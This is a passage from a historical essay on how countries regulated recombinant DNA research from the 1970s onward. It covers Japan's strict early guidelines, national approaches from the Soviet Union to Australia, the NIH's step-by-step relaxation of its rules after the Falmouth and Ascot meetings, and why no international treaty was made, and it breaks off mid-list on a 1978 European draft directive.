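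But the Japanese rules were stricter than the American ones in several ways:

- **Volume.** Nobody could grow more than twenty litres of recombinant culture without special government permission, which was hard to get. Six companies had it by 1983. In the United States, a company needed only a review by its local biosafety committee.
- **Hosts.** With a few exceptions, researchers could use only *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. That ruled out the actinomycetes, a group of bacteria that make many antibiotics.
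- **Unlisted experiments.** The guidelines gave no containment level for some kinds of work, such as infecting whole animals or plants with recombinant organisms. Researchers could not do these experiments until the government had set a level, and it would set one only after somebody had confirmed that the work was safe.

The limit on volume mattered most to companies, because a company that wants to sell insulin has to grow the bacteria in tanks, while a scientist can study a gene in a flask.

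The guidelines covered only government-funded research, apart from some control over large-scale work, so companies could in theory have ignored them. OTA thought this freedom was probably illusory, because companies considered compliance to be in their own interest and nobody had publicised a breach. A lack of publicised breaches is weak evidence when few people are looking for them. Japanese companies lobbied hard to get rid of the twenty-litre rule, which is stronger evidence of compliance, because they would have had little reason to lobby if they had been quietly breaking it.

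### How the Japanese rules loosened

The timing helps explain why Japan began with such strict rules. According to OTA's *Country Summaries*, Japanese companies did not start investing in the new biotechnology until after 1980, so the ministries writing the guidelines faced suspicious newspaper readers but few companies with money at stake. The NIH had also just relaxed its own rules, so the Japanese guidelines were stricter than the American ones from the start.

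Japanese companies then took up recombinant DNA research very quickly. In 1981, no more than ten private companies in Japan had more than ten researchers working on it. A year later, fifty-two of the sixty leading companies in a survey had at least ten. The government encouraged this growth. In 1981 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year programme that brought in fourteen companies and paid all their direct research costs. The Science and Technology Agency also funded company projects, so it was promoting the industry while writing the industry's safety rules. Critics had accused the NIH of the same conflict of interest.

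The government relaxed its rules in stages. Universities at first needed the Ministry of Education's approval for their experiments, but by 1984 the university's president and safety committee could approve all of them except releases into the environment and work with "especially dangerous" organisms. In 1983 the Council for Science and Technology, which advised the prime minister, was preparing to replace the twenty-litre rule with two classes of industrial plant. Plants in the lower class would follow much the same rules as an ordinary microbiology laboratory. The trade ministry issued its own guidelines for industry in 1986.

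Japan dismantled the part of its guidelines that companies most disliked about four years after adopting them. Even then, OTA rated Japan's guidelines the most restrictive of the six sets it compared. OTA also warned that officials in other countries had more discretion than American ones in enforcing rules, so the rules may have been stricter or looser in practice than on paper.

The companies said that the rules handicapped them against foreign competitors. The rules probably did delay some products, but the companies made this argument to get the rules changed. OTA itself expected Japan to be a major competitor because Japanese companies had long experience of growing microorganisms in bulk to make food and chemicals.

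### From guidelines to law

Japan kept using guidelines for another two decades. In April 2000 its Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries published *Guidelines for Application of Recombinant DNA Organisms*. They covered farming and the food industry, and asked organisations to appoint safety managers and set up committees.

In June 2003 the Japanese parliament passed a law to carry out the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on moving living modified organisms between countries. The law took effect in February 2004. Anyone who wants to use a modified organism in the open, such as a crop in a field, needs approval from the responsible ministers. For contained work, ministers set the precautions by ordinance, and the ordinance for research kept the numbered P levels. A laboratory that defies a minister's order to improve its containment can now face criminal penalties.

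Japanese scientists had thus followed guidelines for about twenty-five years before the country had a law on the subject. Parliament passed it to meet an international commitment under the Protocol, which was mainly about trade and the environment, not laboratories. Parliament was not responding to an accident or to scientists ignoring the guidelines.

### COGENE and its survey

The figures for laboratories around the world come largely from COGENE, a committee that the International Council of Scientific Unions set up in 1976. William Whelan, a biochemist at the University of Miami, chaired it, and John Tooze of EMBO was a member. COGENE could gather information and give advice but could not issue orders. Scientists in countries outside Western Europe could use it much as Europeans used EMBO.

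COGENE sent out two questionnaires about national controls, and a group led by S. N. Cohen reported on the answers in 1980. He was almost certainly Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had helped invent the technique and voted against the Asilomar statement.

The figures are rough. Denmark had "several" laboratories and Norway "at least" one, and countries may have counted laboratories differently. The entries add up to some 250 to 270 laboratories, about half of them in the United States, Britain and Japan. Most of the other countries had fewer than ten. The rules had therefore spread much further than the research. The Austrian Research Council had an advisory group on recombinant DNA, although nobody in Austria was doing such research in 1978.

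The survey was also likely to miss the places with the weakest controls. It recorded no laboratories in India or Iran, although a report by the US government's interagency committee had found work going on in 1977 in at least two Indian universities and at the University of Tehran. India had no national committee then and had not acknowledged using any guidelines by 1979, so there may have been nobody to fill in the form properly. Russell concludes that every country in the two reports set up at least a central advisory committee, but this seems to conflict with his own entry on India.

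### Five ways of adopting the rules

Russell sorts the national responses into five patterns. He doesn't assign each country to one, so the examples below are inferences from his descriptions.

| Pattern | Likely examples |
|---|---|
| The American system as a whole, with most decisions made locally | Mexico, Brazil |
| The British system as a whole, with most decisions made centrally | Denmark |
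| The American guidelines, with a central committee like Britain's GMAG | Sweden by 1980 |
| A mixture of the American and British guidelines | Australia, Belgium, Taiwan |
| A country's own system, sometimes after using one of the others | Japan, Canada, Italy, the Soviet Union |

Countries that wrote their own rules usually had the American and British texts in front of them, so these rules were less independent than they might seem. Italy wrote its own rules and Canada had a distinctive scale of containment, but neither rethought the problem from the beginning. Every country kept the basic idea of matching precautions to a guess about the hazard.

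Some countries also borrowed from others that had copied the American guidelines. Bulgaria combined the American guidelines with the Soviet ones, and Czechoslovakia drew on those of the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany. East Germany borrowed from the American, British and Dutch guidelines. In Yugoslavia, a private group of scientists began discussing the subject in November 1976, and the national committee that followed got help from the French. Many Mexican scientists had trained in the United States, which helps explain why Mexico chose the American guidelines.

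Governments usually enforced the rules by controlling research grants, and rarely by legislation. Several considered a law but either rejected it or could not get the interested parties to agree. Russell adds that a law seemed too inflexible because ideas about the risk kept changing. The Soviet Union, Canada and Australia show how law, grants and goodwill worked in practice.

### The Soviet Union: legal force

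A Soviet commission drafted guidelines that took account of the American and British ones but, unlike either, were legally binding as a whole. They stated that "Persons guilty of violating these guidelines shall be held legally responsible". Inspectors could stop an experiment, and the specified penalty was loss of the licence to do the work. The rules covered industry as well as research institutes. Local safety commissions, the state sanitary inspectorate and a control group of eight scientists were supposed to monitor compliance.

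Other communist governments took a similar approach. Hungary gave the American guidelines legal force, Czechoslovakia could fine violators, and East Germany made its rules compulsory for universities and industry. Binding rules were probably easier to adopt there than in the United States, because the state owned the companies and there was no private industry to lobby against a law. Soviet requirements also applied in the individual republics. According to a survey of national biotechnology rules by UNIDO, the United Nations' industrial development agency, the Byelorussian authorities classified microorganisms by danger using standards set by the Soviet health ministry.

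On paper, the Soviet rules were among the strongest anywhere. In its report, COGENE counted only six Soviet laboratories, all working at fairly low levels of containment. But the Soviet Union was also running a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, as defectors later revealed. A questionnaire about safety guidelines would not have uncovered this. A government can adopt the same rules as other countries, and even make them legally binding, while hiding the work that would worry those countries most.

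### Canada: grants

Canada's Medical Research Council set up a committee soon after Asilomar and circulated a draft widely before the NIH had finished its own text. The final Canadian guidelines appeared in February 1977. They had three levels of biological containment and six levels of physical containment, compared with four physical levels in the American and British guidelines.

In Canada, the Council applied the guidelines to all the research it funded, and two other public funders agreed to do the same. As in the United States, the scientist in charge was responsible for safety and the institution had to set up a biohazards committee. But a central committee decided the containment level for each proposed experiment, as GMAG did in Britain. Five of its nine members were laymen, including a lawyer and a businessman, and only one of the four scientists was using recombinant DNA techniques.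 Canada therefore went further than Britain in keeping decisions away from the people who wanted to do the experiments.

The Council also considered itself responsible for providing the equipment laboratories needed to comply. This removed a common excuse for not complying, since scientists in many other countries complained about the cost of the equipment. But the guidelines did not bind a Canadian company spending its own money. Canada considered a law like Britain's to cover such companies but had not adopted one by 1979.

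### Australia: goodwill

Australia had sixteen laboratories in 1980, more than France. The Australian Academy of Science quickly set up a temporary committee in response to the Berg letter, and two of its members went to Asilomar. A standing committee of eight scientists, with no members from other groups, then wrote the guidelines and reviewed proposals.

Australia's committee took its physical containment rules from the British code and its biological containment rules from the American one. The ESF and EMBO had warned European governments against this kind of mixing, but Australia took the stronger half of each code, so the combination should have been at least as strict as either original. The committee also postponed a group of experiments that it thought too dangerous.

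Compliance was voluntary, although some grant agencies required it. The committee argued that so few scientists would do the work that it could easily identify them, and that they would hold one another to the guidelines. This was reasonable for sixteen laboratories, where a scientist who cut corners would have to face colleagues who knew about it. It would not have worked as well in a country with hundreds of laboratories, or with companies that kept their work secret. Finland relied on goodwill even more heavily. It had a central committee of twenty-seven members for three laboratories, and it did not report using grants to enforce its guidelines.

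In April 1979 a committee of the University of Melbourne's assembly finished a two-year investigation and called for a halt to recombinant DNA work. It objected to Australia's reliance on voluntary guidelines rather than legal regulation, and wanted a national debate on the ethical and social questions. Researchers in the field dismissed the report, and the work went on.

By 1980 the Academy had loosened its guidelines in line with the American and British changes and hoped to hand the monitoring over to the government. By December 1989 a government body, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee, was issuing the guidelines.

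## How the rules were relaxed

Australia was copying a change that had begun in the United States soon after the first rules appeared. Within six months of the NIH Guidelines' release in June 1976, Fredrickson thought they needed revising, and the RAC started a new draft in January 1977. By the end of 1981, most gene-splicing experiments fell outside the Guidelines.

The NIH relaxed the rules partly because biologists gathered evidence that *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain most of them used, was much safer than people at Asilomar had feared. Competition also played a part, since some European laboratories had begun experiments that Americans could not yet do, and American scientists did not want to fall behind. The effects of evidence and competition are hard to separate, because many of the people who gathered the evidence were also waiting to do the experiments.

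### The Falmouth workshop

Fredrickson conceded that molecular biologists had written the 1976 rules without enough advice from specialists in infection. In June 1977 the NIH brought such specialists together in Falmouth, Massachusetts, at a meeting chaired by Sherwood Gorbach, an infectious disease physician. They pooled old and new findings about E. coli K-12 but ran no new tests there.

Some of the evidence came from volunteers who had swallowed K-12 and got rid of it within days. More came from Samuel Formal's group at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which had tried to make the strain dangerous by giving it stretches of chromosome from *Shigella*, the bacterium that causes dysentery. The hybrids still did not cause disease in animals.

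The participants also considered what a gut bacterium needs to cause an epidemic. It has to survive the stomach, hold on to the gut wall against the bacteria already living there, do damage, and reach the next person in large enough numbers to infect them too. That takes many genes working together, and K-12, after half a century in the laboratory, lacks several of them. A gene-splicing experiment adds very little DNA. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a history by the NIH official Talbot, puts the usual insert at one gene or less, in a cell that already has thousands.

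Gorbach wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". Kennedy's bill to regulate the research had just cleared its Senate committee, so the news was useful to the scientists lobbying against it. By October Berg had also changed his mind and opposed the legislation then before the House.

Accounts differ on how much the experts agreed. According to Talbot, they found K-12 harmless and thought that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson wrote only of the "improbability" that it could become an *epidemic* pathogen. The difference matters to laboratory workers, because a bacterium could make one person ill without spreading. Some participants also protested afterwards that the meeting had not agreed about the risk that K-12 would survive just long enough to pass its plasmid to hardier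 gut bacteria.

The word "cannot" was also too strong. In 1983 Formal and his colleagues reported that K-12 carrying a large *Shigella* plasmid and several pieces of the *Shigella* chromosome invaded cells and inflamed the gut in animals. But this took deliberate work by specialists using genes from a known pathogen, so it does little to revive the fear that a piece of monkey DNA would do the same by accident.

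### A mouse virus in bacteria

The Falmouth meeting did not resolve whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes could infect people with the virus, the worry that had led Berg to postpone his experiment. Two teams tested this using polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice. Polyoma suited the test because a tiny dose infects a mouse, a blood test can detect the antibodies an infected mouse makes, and the virus is not known to harm people.

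Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the American study, the experiment that the plaintiff in *Mack v. Califano* had tried to stop. Their group joined polyoma DNA to a plasmid and put the plasmid into weakened K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected others with them, and none of the mice became infected.

They also injected mice with the DNA without the bacteria. Polyoma DNA cut back out of the plasmid infected the mice, so cloning had not damaged it. The joined molecule did not infect mice if it contained a single copy of the virus's DNA, but molecules with two copies end to end could, though far less readily than the virus itself.

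This is because polyoma's DNA is a ring, which a researcher has to cut open before inserting it. A single inserted copy is therefore broken at one point, but two copies end to end contain one unbroken set of genes, which a mouse cell can close into a ring again.

The group published its results in *Science* in March 1979, two months after the NIH's first major revision took effect. The NIH may well have known the results earlier, since its own staff did the work, but other scientists could not check them in print before the rules changed.

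EMBO's committee had proposed a similar study at its first meeting, in February 1976. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that the committee hoped to measure the risks and reduce the restrictions. GMAG had to approve the protocol. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London and the microbiological laboratory at Porton Down took part, and the work took two years. The committee discussed the results in February 1980. The original plan had been to introduce the bacteria into mice, but the results the committee cited came from mouse cells grown in dishes. None of the recombinant molecules was as infective as plain polyoma DNA, and most were significantly less so.

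This experiment deserves scrutiny because its sponsors wanted a particular answer. However, it could easily have produced a result that embarrassed them, and what it found matched the American result.

### What the experiments could not test

Both teams worked with one virus. They did not test bacteria that make a hormone or a toxin, although Fredrickson's own example of a hazard in 1976 was a "rogue" bacterium producing insulin. They also did not follow plasmids through wild gut bacteria for months or try hosts other than *E. coli*.

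Finding no infections in a group of mice is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of *n* mice is infected, the true infection rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate about 5 per cent of such experiments would find no infections. With 300 mice, for example, the rate could be as high as one in a hundred. No affordable experiment could directly rule out a one-in-a-million accident, and by 1983, according to Talbot, researchers had made millions of recombinant clones.

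The comparison with the virus itself was more reassuring. Virologists already grew polyoma and similar viruses in ordinary laboratories, and nobody was trying to stop them. If putting the viral DNA into bacteria made infection much harder, the new work was probably safer than growing the viruses.

Experience also built up, and Talbot notes that after ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories, nobody had demonstrated any actual hazard. This is good evidence against a large epidemic, which doctors would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against occasional illness among laboratory staff, because few laboratories were looking for it and symptoms such as an upset stomach have many possible causes.

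### Tooze at the NIH hearing

In November 1977, before the mouse results were in, EMBO's committee called for much lower containment, especially for work with K-12, and criticised the American rules on viral DNA as too strict. France meanwhile allowed the adenovirus experiment at P3, which required P4 in the United States.

John Tooze presented the committee's case at the NIH's public hearing in mid-December and proposed that Europeans and Americans jointly review the containment levels for animal viruses. The *New York Times* reported that a British scientist invited to the hearing had described studies already under way in Europe that American rules still barred. His remark turned a technical complaint into a question about whether the United States was restricting its own research needlessly.

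Six weeks later, from 27 to 29 January 1978, virologists from the United States and six European countries met at Ascot, near London. Tooze organised the workshop with Rowe and Martin. GMAG received no official invitation, although the meeting was in Britain.

The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus, and usually less so. They recommended much lower containment for most viruses. Their argument was reasonable, because bare viral DNA inside a gut bacterium lacks the virus's means of entering cells. But the argument assumed that the bacteria would not carry the genes into tissues or species that the virus could not reach on its own. The polyoma experiments were supposed to check this assumption.

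The European Science Foundation's liaison committee endorsed the Ascot conclusions in May. *Nature* then wrongly reported that the NIH was trying to mislead the Europeans about its plans. Tooze called it a "stupid and destructive article" and pressed the Foundation to put things right. He said the NIH had shared more information than almost any European national committee. The Foundation's secretary general wrote to *Nature* in July to defend the good relations between the NIH and the Europeans.

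Fredrickson's history of the revision mentions the extra meetings of virus experts but not European competition. Cassata and de Chadarevian treat EMBO's pressure as a fundamental influence. The timing supports them, at least for viral DNA. The NIH had the Ascot conclusions nine weeks after EMBO's committee complained, and more than a year before the NIH's own mouse experiments were published. European pressure probably explains less of the change for K-12 generally, because Falmouth came first and the Americans were already rewriting the rules.

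EMBO's committee, which had cited Europe's looser practice to the NIH, soon cited the NIH's looser rules to European governments. In December 1978 it endorsed the revised American rules for Western Europe and argued that stricter rules at home would put European biologists "at a disadvantage". It supported relaxation in France and Switzerland and advised against the British scheme devised by Sydney Brenner, one of its members. By February 1980 it wanted "a radical simplification".

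Scientists had a strong reason to tell their national committee when a foreign rule was looser, and much less reason to mention one that was stricter. Comparisons between countries therefore mostly led to looser rules, even if governments still cared about safety.

### The December 1978 revision

The RAC presented its new draft in September 1977, but the NIH took fifteen more months to issue it. Much of the delay came from arguments over procedure. In July 1978 the department that oversaw the NIH published a new proposal, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register* with its explanations and environmental assessment. The NIH mailed it to more than 2,500 people. In September the department's chief lawyer, Peter Libassi, chaired another hearing, and 170 people and organisations sent written comments. Fredrickson's staff also met environmentalists, drug companies and members of local safety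 committees.

The new Guidelines came out on 22 December 1978 and took effect on 2 January 1979. Talbot lists the main changes:

- Most experiments dropped to lower levels of containment.
- Some experiments that the NIH thought least hazardous no longer came under the Guidelines at all.
- The RAC grew to twenty-five voting members, at least six of them with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. Each university's safety committee had to include two people from outside the university to represent the local community.
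- Anyone could now propose an amendment. The NIH had to publish it at least thirty days before a RAC meeting, and the RAC had to discuss it in public.

The last change fixed the fault that had kept the 1976 text from being amended. The NIH then amended the Guidelines about every three months, and nearly every important amendment loosened them. The public gained more say over the rules as they came to cover less. Fredrickson was open about the purpose of the consultation, writing that it left even the most fervent dissident with no grounds to complain that the public had not been heard.

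The revision also moved the burden of proof. In 1976 a scientist who wanted lower containment had to supply the evidence for it. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that the new text suggested putting the burden on whoever wanted special precautions. The burden of proof decides the outcome when nobody has good evidence either way. Experiments with random monkey DNA in K-12 were considered suspect in 1976 because nobody could show that they were safe, but under the new approach they could go ahead unless somebody showed that they were dangerous.

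The NIH published its formal plan to assess the risks of recombinant DNA in April 1979, three months after the looser rules took effect. Some experiments, including the polyoma study, had already started, but a regulator that put the evidence first would have written the plan before revising the rules.

### From P4 to no rule at all

The RAC had placed random fragments of primate DNA at the top of its permitted experiments in 1976. The same experiment, with the fragments cloned in K-12, went through the revisions like this:

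| Guidelines in force | Containment for random primate DNA in K-12 | What the researcher had to tell the NIH |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | P3 + EK3, or P4 + EK2 | Full details, before starting |
| January 1979 | P2 + EK2, or P3 + EK1 | Details of the experiment |
| January 1980 | P1 + EK1 | Usually nothing; the local safety committee kept a record |
| July 1981 | None; exempt | Nothing |

In just over five years, the rules for one experiment went from requiring, in practice, one of the country's few maximum-security laboratories to letting a student do it on an open bench without telling the NIH.

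The 1981 exemption had the widest effect. It covered work with K-12 and a few other hosts, and according to Johnson, about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12. Some kinds of K-12 work stayed under the rules, so the exact share of exempt experiments is uncertain, but it was clearly a large majority. Members of the local safety committees had requested the exemption. They had read a great many proposals by then, and the exemption would also spare them paperwork.

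Companies benefited too. The 1978 guidelines still required the NIH director's approval for some cultures above ten litres, the scale drug companies needed for production. Firms voluntarily submitted proposals to make human insulin, growth hormone, interferon and the hormone somatostatin, and the NIH approved them after RAC review. In January 1980 the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the guidelines, explaining how companies could register their work and how the agency would protect their secrets. In April it published containment advice for large-scale production, which gave firms a standard for building their plants. By 1983 fifty-one companies had registered their safety committees.

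### The proposal for a voluntary code

In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar conference, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code of laboratory practice. They wanted to lower the containment required for most experiments and keep the list of banned experiments. They also wanted to abolish all penalties, so the NIH could no longer have withdrawn a grant from anyone who ignored its advice.

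The RAC sent the idea to a working group under Susan Gottesman, an NIH scientist. The group did not agree that the rules should be voluntary, but it was willing to drop the detailed requirements for who sat on local committees. In September Baltimore proposed a compromise, which the RAC amended and published for comment in December. The RAC's version went further than the original in one respect, by replacing the bans with warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving organisms new drug resistance.

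Gottesman's rival text appeared three days later. It kept the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required a local committee or the NIH to review certain experiments beforehand. In February 1982 the RAC chose Gottesman's version by seventeen to three, and the NIH published it in April.

Even scientists who thought the hazards slight had reasons to keep some rules mandatory. Several towns, including Cambridge, Princeton and Berkeley, had made the NIH Guidelines compulsory, as had New York State and Maryland. If the NIH had made its rules optional, these places might have written their own, creating the patchwork of local rules that universities had been trying to avoid since 1976. Once most experiments were exempt, mandatory rules also affected only the few scientists who wanted to do something unusual.

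In June 1982 the RAC discussed adding to the Guidelines a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against the ban, reasoning that the 1972 convention on biological weapons already covered such work. Berg's group had also cut the subject from its letter in 1974.

### Susan Wright's criticism

The historian Susan Wright, of the University of Michigan, has given the fullest argument that evidence did not settle the dispute. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that it ended "through the exertion of social interests", not because anyone had solved the technical problems. The interests she names include governments, transnational corporations, genetic engineering firms, scientists and sections of the public.

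Her criticism applies first to who took part. The virologists at Ascot stood to gain from lower containment for viral DNA, and two of the organisers were running the American risk experiments. The evidence was also narrow. Participants at Falmouth concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic, the question most likely to get a reassuring answer, and paid less attention to the people who handled the bacteria every day. Public reports then treated that answer as covering recombinant DNA in general.

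Critics also objected that the Falmouth and Ascot meetings were closed, with scientists attending by invitation. In April 1979 COGENE and the Royal Society held another invited conference, at Wye College in Kent, where scientists from many countries reviewed the risks and the rules. The scientists who ran it wanted fewer restrictions. William Gartland read Fredrickson's history of the Guidelines there. Fredrickson had written that people might one day regard the whole affair as "a social aberration", with the Guidelines preserved under glass.

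The scientists had a fair reply to criticism about who took part. People who understood gut bacteria were bound to be scientists, and the specialists attended the Falmouth meeting because the gene-splicers had known too little about infection. The formal decisions were also unusually open. The NIH published thousands of pages of letters, transcripts and drafts and placed them in some 600 libraries. Wright herself relied on that kind of record, and she suggests that genetic engineering may be the best documented technology ever to come out of a laboratory.

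Talbot concludes that several lines of scientific evidence showed that the hazards were overestimated at first. Almost fifty years of safe work with K-12 make it hard to disagree, but that record does not answer Wright's point about the process. The scientists could have been right about K-12 and still have pushed to relax the rules before they had published enough evidence, because they were worried about rivals. The rules on viral DNA look like such a case. The exemption for K-12 looks much better supported, since it came four years after Falmouth and after a great deal of uneventful work.

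Writing in 1984, Russell found that scientists were well organised internationally and kept the dominant say despite the political controversy, and that governments settled for satisfactory precautions because nobody could work out the best ones. This account fits the sequence of revisions better than one based on evidence alone or self-interest alone.

### The Guidelines since 1982

The preference for regulating only demonstrated risks spread beyond the NIH. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework, which divided responsibility for biotechnology products among existing agencies. Wolt and Wolf (2018), in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, describe the framework as placing the burden of proof on those who want regulation. Under a 1992 update, agencies were to address risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote".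 The signatories of the Berg letter, by contrast, had asked for a pause while admitting that the risk was only potential.

Wolt and Wolf note that the NIH also extended its guidelines in the early 1980s to cover releases into the environment and human gene therapy, which puts genes into patients to treat disease. Martin Cline had tried gene therapy in 1980 without permission. The RAC reviewed proposed trials in public. The first one it approved began in 1990 with a girl who had a severe inherited immune deficiency. The committee came to spend much more time on gene therapy than on containment.

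The RAC's review of gene therapy trials shrank too. The Food and Drug Administration also had to authorise each trial, and researchers complained about the duplication. In the 1990s the NIH gave up its power to approve or reject individual trials, and from 2016 the RAC reviewed only exceptional ones. In April 2019 the NIH ended its special review of gene therapy trials and replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which was to advise on emerging technologies generally and had no list of experiments to review.

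The Guidelines outlasted the committee that wrote them. In 2013 the NIH extended the Guidelines to chemically synthesized DNA and RNA, and in 2024 it added requirements for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. In 2025 it told institutions to publish the minutes of their safety committees' meetings and began a broader review of its biosafety policy.

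In 2026, fifty years after the first edition, the Guidelines are still a condition of NIH funding and not a general law. Institutions that receive the funding must follow them even for projects funded by others. Local committees do nearly all the reviewing, and most cloning in E. coli K-12 is still exempt. The exemption does not cover DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, genes for potent toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres, a threshold that dates from Asilomar.

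## Why no treaty was made, and the international rules that came later

The NIH could amend its Guidelines every three months because it did not need any other government's consent. A treaty would have needed the consent of every country that joined. No government seems to have proposed one for laboratory research on recombinant DNA, though governments made treaties on neighbouring subjects in the same decade. A draft European Community directive of December 1978 was the closest they came to a binding international rule on the research itself. Twenty months later the European Commission replaced the draft with a request that laboratories register their work.

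### Scientists and the United Nations agencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) was the obvious place to negotiate an agreement, since most countries belonged to it and it had long dealt with dangerous germs. Martin Kaplan, who worked for the WHO and had raised the question of weapons at the Pugwash conference, tried to get an invitation to Asilomar as its representative, but Berg did not give him one. Russell reports that Berg thought the WHO too bureaucratic and preferred the International Council of Scientific Unions, the federation that later set up COGENE. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, John Kendrew recalled that Berg "didn't want any official delegations from anybody". EMBO could pay for half a dozen Europeans to attend, but only those Berg and Kendrew had agreed on.

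Berg's choice not to invite official delegates made sense for a conference that had to finish in three and a half days, because delegates would have had to consult their governments. It also meant that nobody at Asilomar could commit a government to anything.

Kaplan took the subject to the WHO's Advisory Committee on Medical Research in June 1975. The committee advised weighing the hazards and benefits of recombinant DNA in the same way as for other microbiological research. A year later the WHO was planning a safety programme with working groups on laboratories, emergency treatment, safe practice and the shipping of infectious material. Its most useful suggestion was to keep a register of experts and isolation facilities, and to arrange in advance to move patients and specialists across borders if a dangerous organism escaped, which hardly anyone else was planning for.

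The WHO did not try to write rules for the research. The report prepared for its advisory committee in 1976 concluded that nobody could make recommendations covering all projects, nationally or internationally, and suggested that EMBO or the International Council of Scientific Unions might centralise advice. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, describe the NIH Guidelines as a response to a WHO proposal to apply the safety methods of microbiology to recombinant DNA. That is unlikely, because the RAC had been drafting them since May 1975, starting from the Asilomar statement.

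The WHO would also probably not have guarded safety better than the scientists. In 1977 it judged safety at Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory in Birmingham too weak for the laboratory to become a collaborating centre. Yet it gave him $7,500 for his research the same year, and it told neither the university nor the British health department about its exchanges with him. Like the NIH and the Japanese ministries, the WHO wanted to promote research as well as make it safe.

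Other United Nations agencies did less. In 1975 a cell research organisation under UNESCO, the agency for education and science, passed a resolution expressing the hope that regulation would not impede progress. The environment programme considered only the engineering of crops to take nitrogen from the air. A British education official told Russell he was relieved that bodies like UNESCO had stayed out. Russell took this to be the general view in Whitehall, where officials preferred organisations small enough to reach agreement. EMBO and the ESF were small enough, but neither could represent Japan or the Soviet Union.

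Scientists' organisations were quicker than governments but less accountable. When COGENE planned its 1979 conference at Wye College, the organisers first gave the impression that no journalists would attend. They then agreed to admit three British science writers on condition that they sent no reports from the meeting, and dropped that condition only the day before it opened. *Nature* warned that people might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that there were things to hide. Edward Yoxen, a critic whom Russell quotes, called COGENE "a pressure group for minimal regulation". Its members had connections in governments around the world, so they could press their case without a formal negotiation in which critics might also have taken part.

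### Two treaties from the same decade

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful, protective or preventive justification. It has 188 member states, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

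The convention judges research by its purpose, so it does little to regulate a laboratory's methods. A scientist may clone a toxin gene to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, even if the two experiments look identical. In February 1984 the RAC approved a proposal from two microbiologists in the US military's medical corps to clone a toxin gene from a strain of *E. coli*. Critics of military research worried about the work, but the convention allowed it if its purpose was protective. The convention also has no rules on how securely a laboratory must handle a toxin it may legally keep.

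Governments could agree on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it required little of them. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty has no inspection system. Imperiale and Casadevall credit it with helping to keep the world safe from biological warfare, and note that there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another since it took effect. But states may have had military reasons to avoid such weapons anyway. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, and it still ran a secret weapons programme. A treaty on laboratory safety without inspections could have failed in the same way.

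The Budapest Treaty of April 1977 solved a much smaller problem, the deposit of microorganisms for patents. An inventor who wants a patent has to describe the invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and a written description of a microorganism is often not enough. More and more countries therefore wanted a sample in a recognised collection, and inventors had to pay for a separate deposit in each country. Britain proposed an international solution, and twenty-nine states sent delegates to Budapest. Under the treaty, one deposit in an approved collection counts in every member country.

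The World Intellectual Property Organization, which convened the meeting, had been a United Nations agency since 1974, though Russell describes it as an independent body run by scientific societies. So a universal organisation did produce a treaty on microorganisms while biologists were arguing about containment. The Budapest Treaty saved every patent applicant money and gave no country an advantage over another. A containment treaty would have burdened its members, and a country that stayed out might have gained from their restraint.

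### Would a treaty have been too slow?

Russell thinks that competition made it hard to harmonise the rules, because a state willing to accept more risk could get ahead. He adds that the more countries an agreement covers, the harder it is to reach and then to make legally uniform. Estimates of the risk also fell as experiments and experience with *E. coli* K-12 accumulated, so governments had less and less reason to accept the burdens of an agreement.

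The usual practical objection to a treaty was that the rules changed too fast. The Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years from signature to entry into force, and the Budapest Treaty took more than three. A treaty setting out the NIH's containment levels, signed in June 1976 and ratified at the same pace, would have taken effect in mid-1979, after the NIH had lowered most of those levels.

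A treaty can leave its details open to quick revision. The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species lists the species in appendices. Member states can change the main lists by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member that does not formally object. Governments could have put the containment levels in a similar appendix and used the main text to require every country to have a national committee and cover private laboratories. They never tried this, so the need for speed alone can't explain the absence of a treaty. The people who knew the subject best did not want one, and the governments they advised had no strong reason to overrule them.

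### The draft directive of December 1978

The European Community could already bind its nine members without a new treaty by issuing a directive, which obliges member states to achieve a result but lets them choose the means. In January 1977 the Commission's research department invited the heads of the national advisory committees to Brussels. They raised little objection to a directive, provided it was not too detailed.

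The Commission submitted its draft to the Council, where the member governments' ministers decide, in December 1978. According to the Directorate General for Research & Documentation's *Note on Community action and national legislation concerning recombinant DNA work* (1982), written in the European Parliament's research service, the Commission gave six grounds:

1. Member states ought to have similar rules.
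2. A law on this subject would set an example for regulating other modern technologies.
3. The hazards were serious.
4. More and more laboratories were using the techniques.
5. Microorganisms cross borders.
6. Private laboratories escaped controls that worked through public grants.

The last two were the strongest, since no country could deal with the fifth alone and funding agencies could not deal with the sixth. The third was poorly argued. Russell records that the Commission inferred that the hazards were serious because laboratories were using expensive equipment to guard against them, but this showed only that people were worried.

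The draft had four main provisions:

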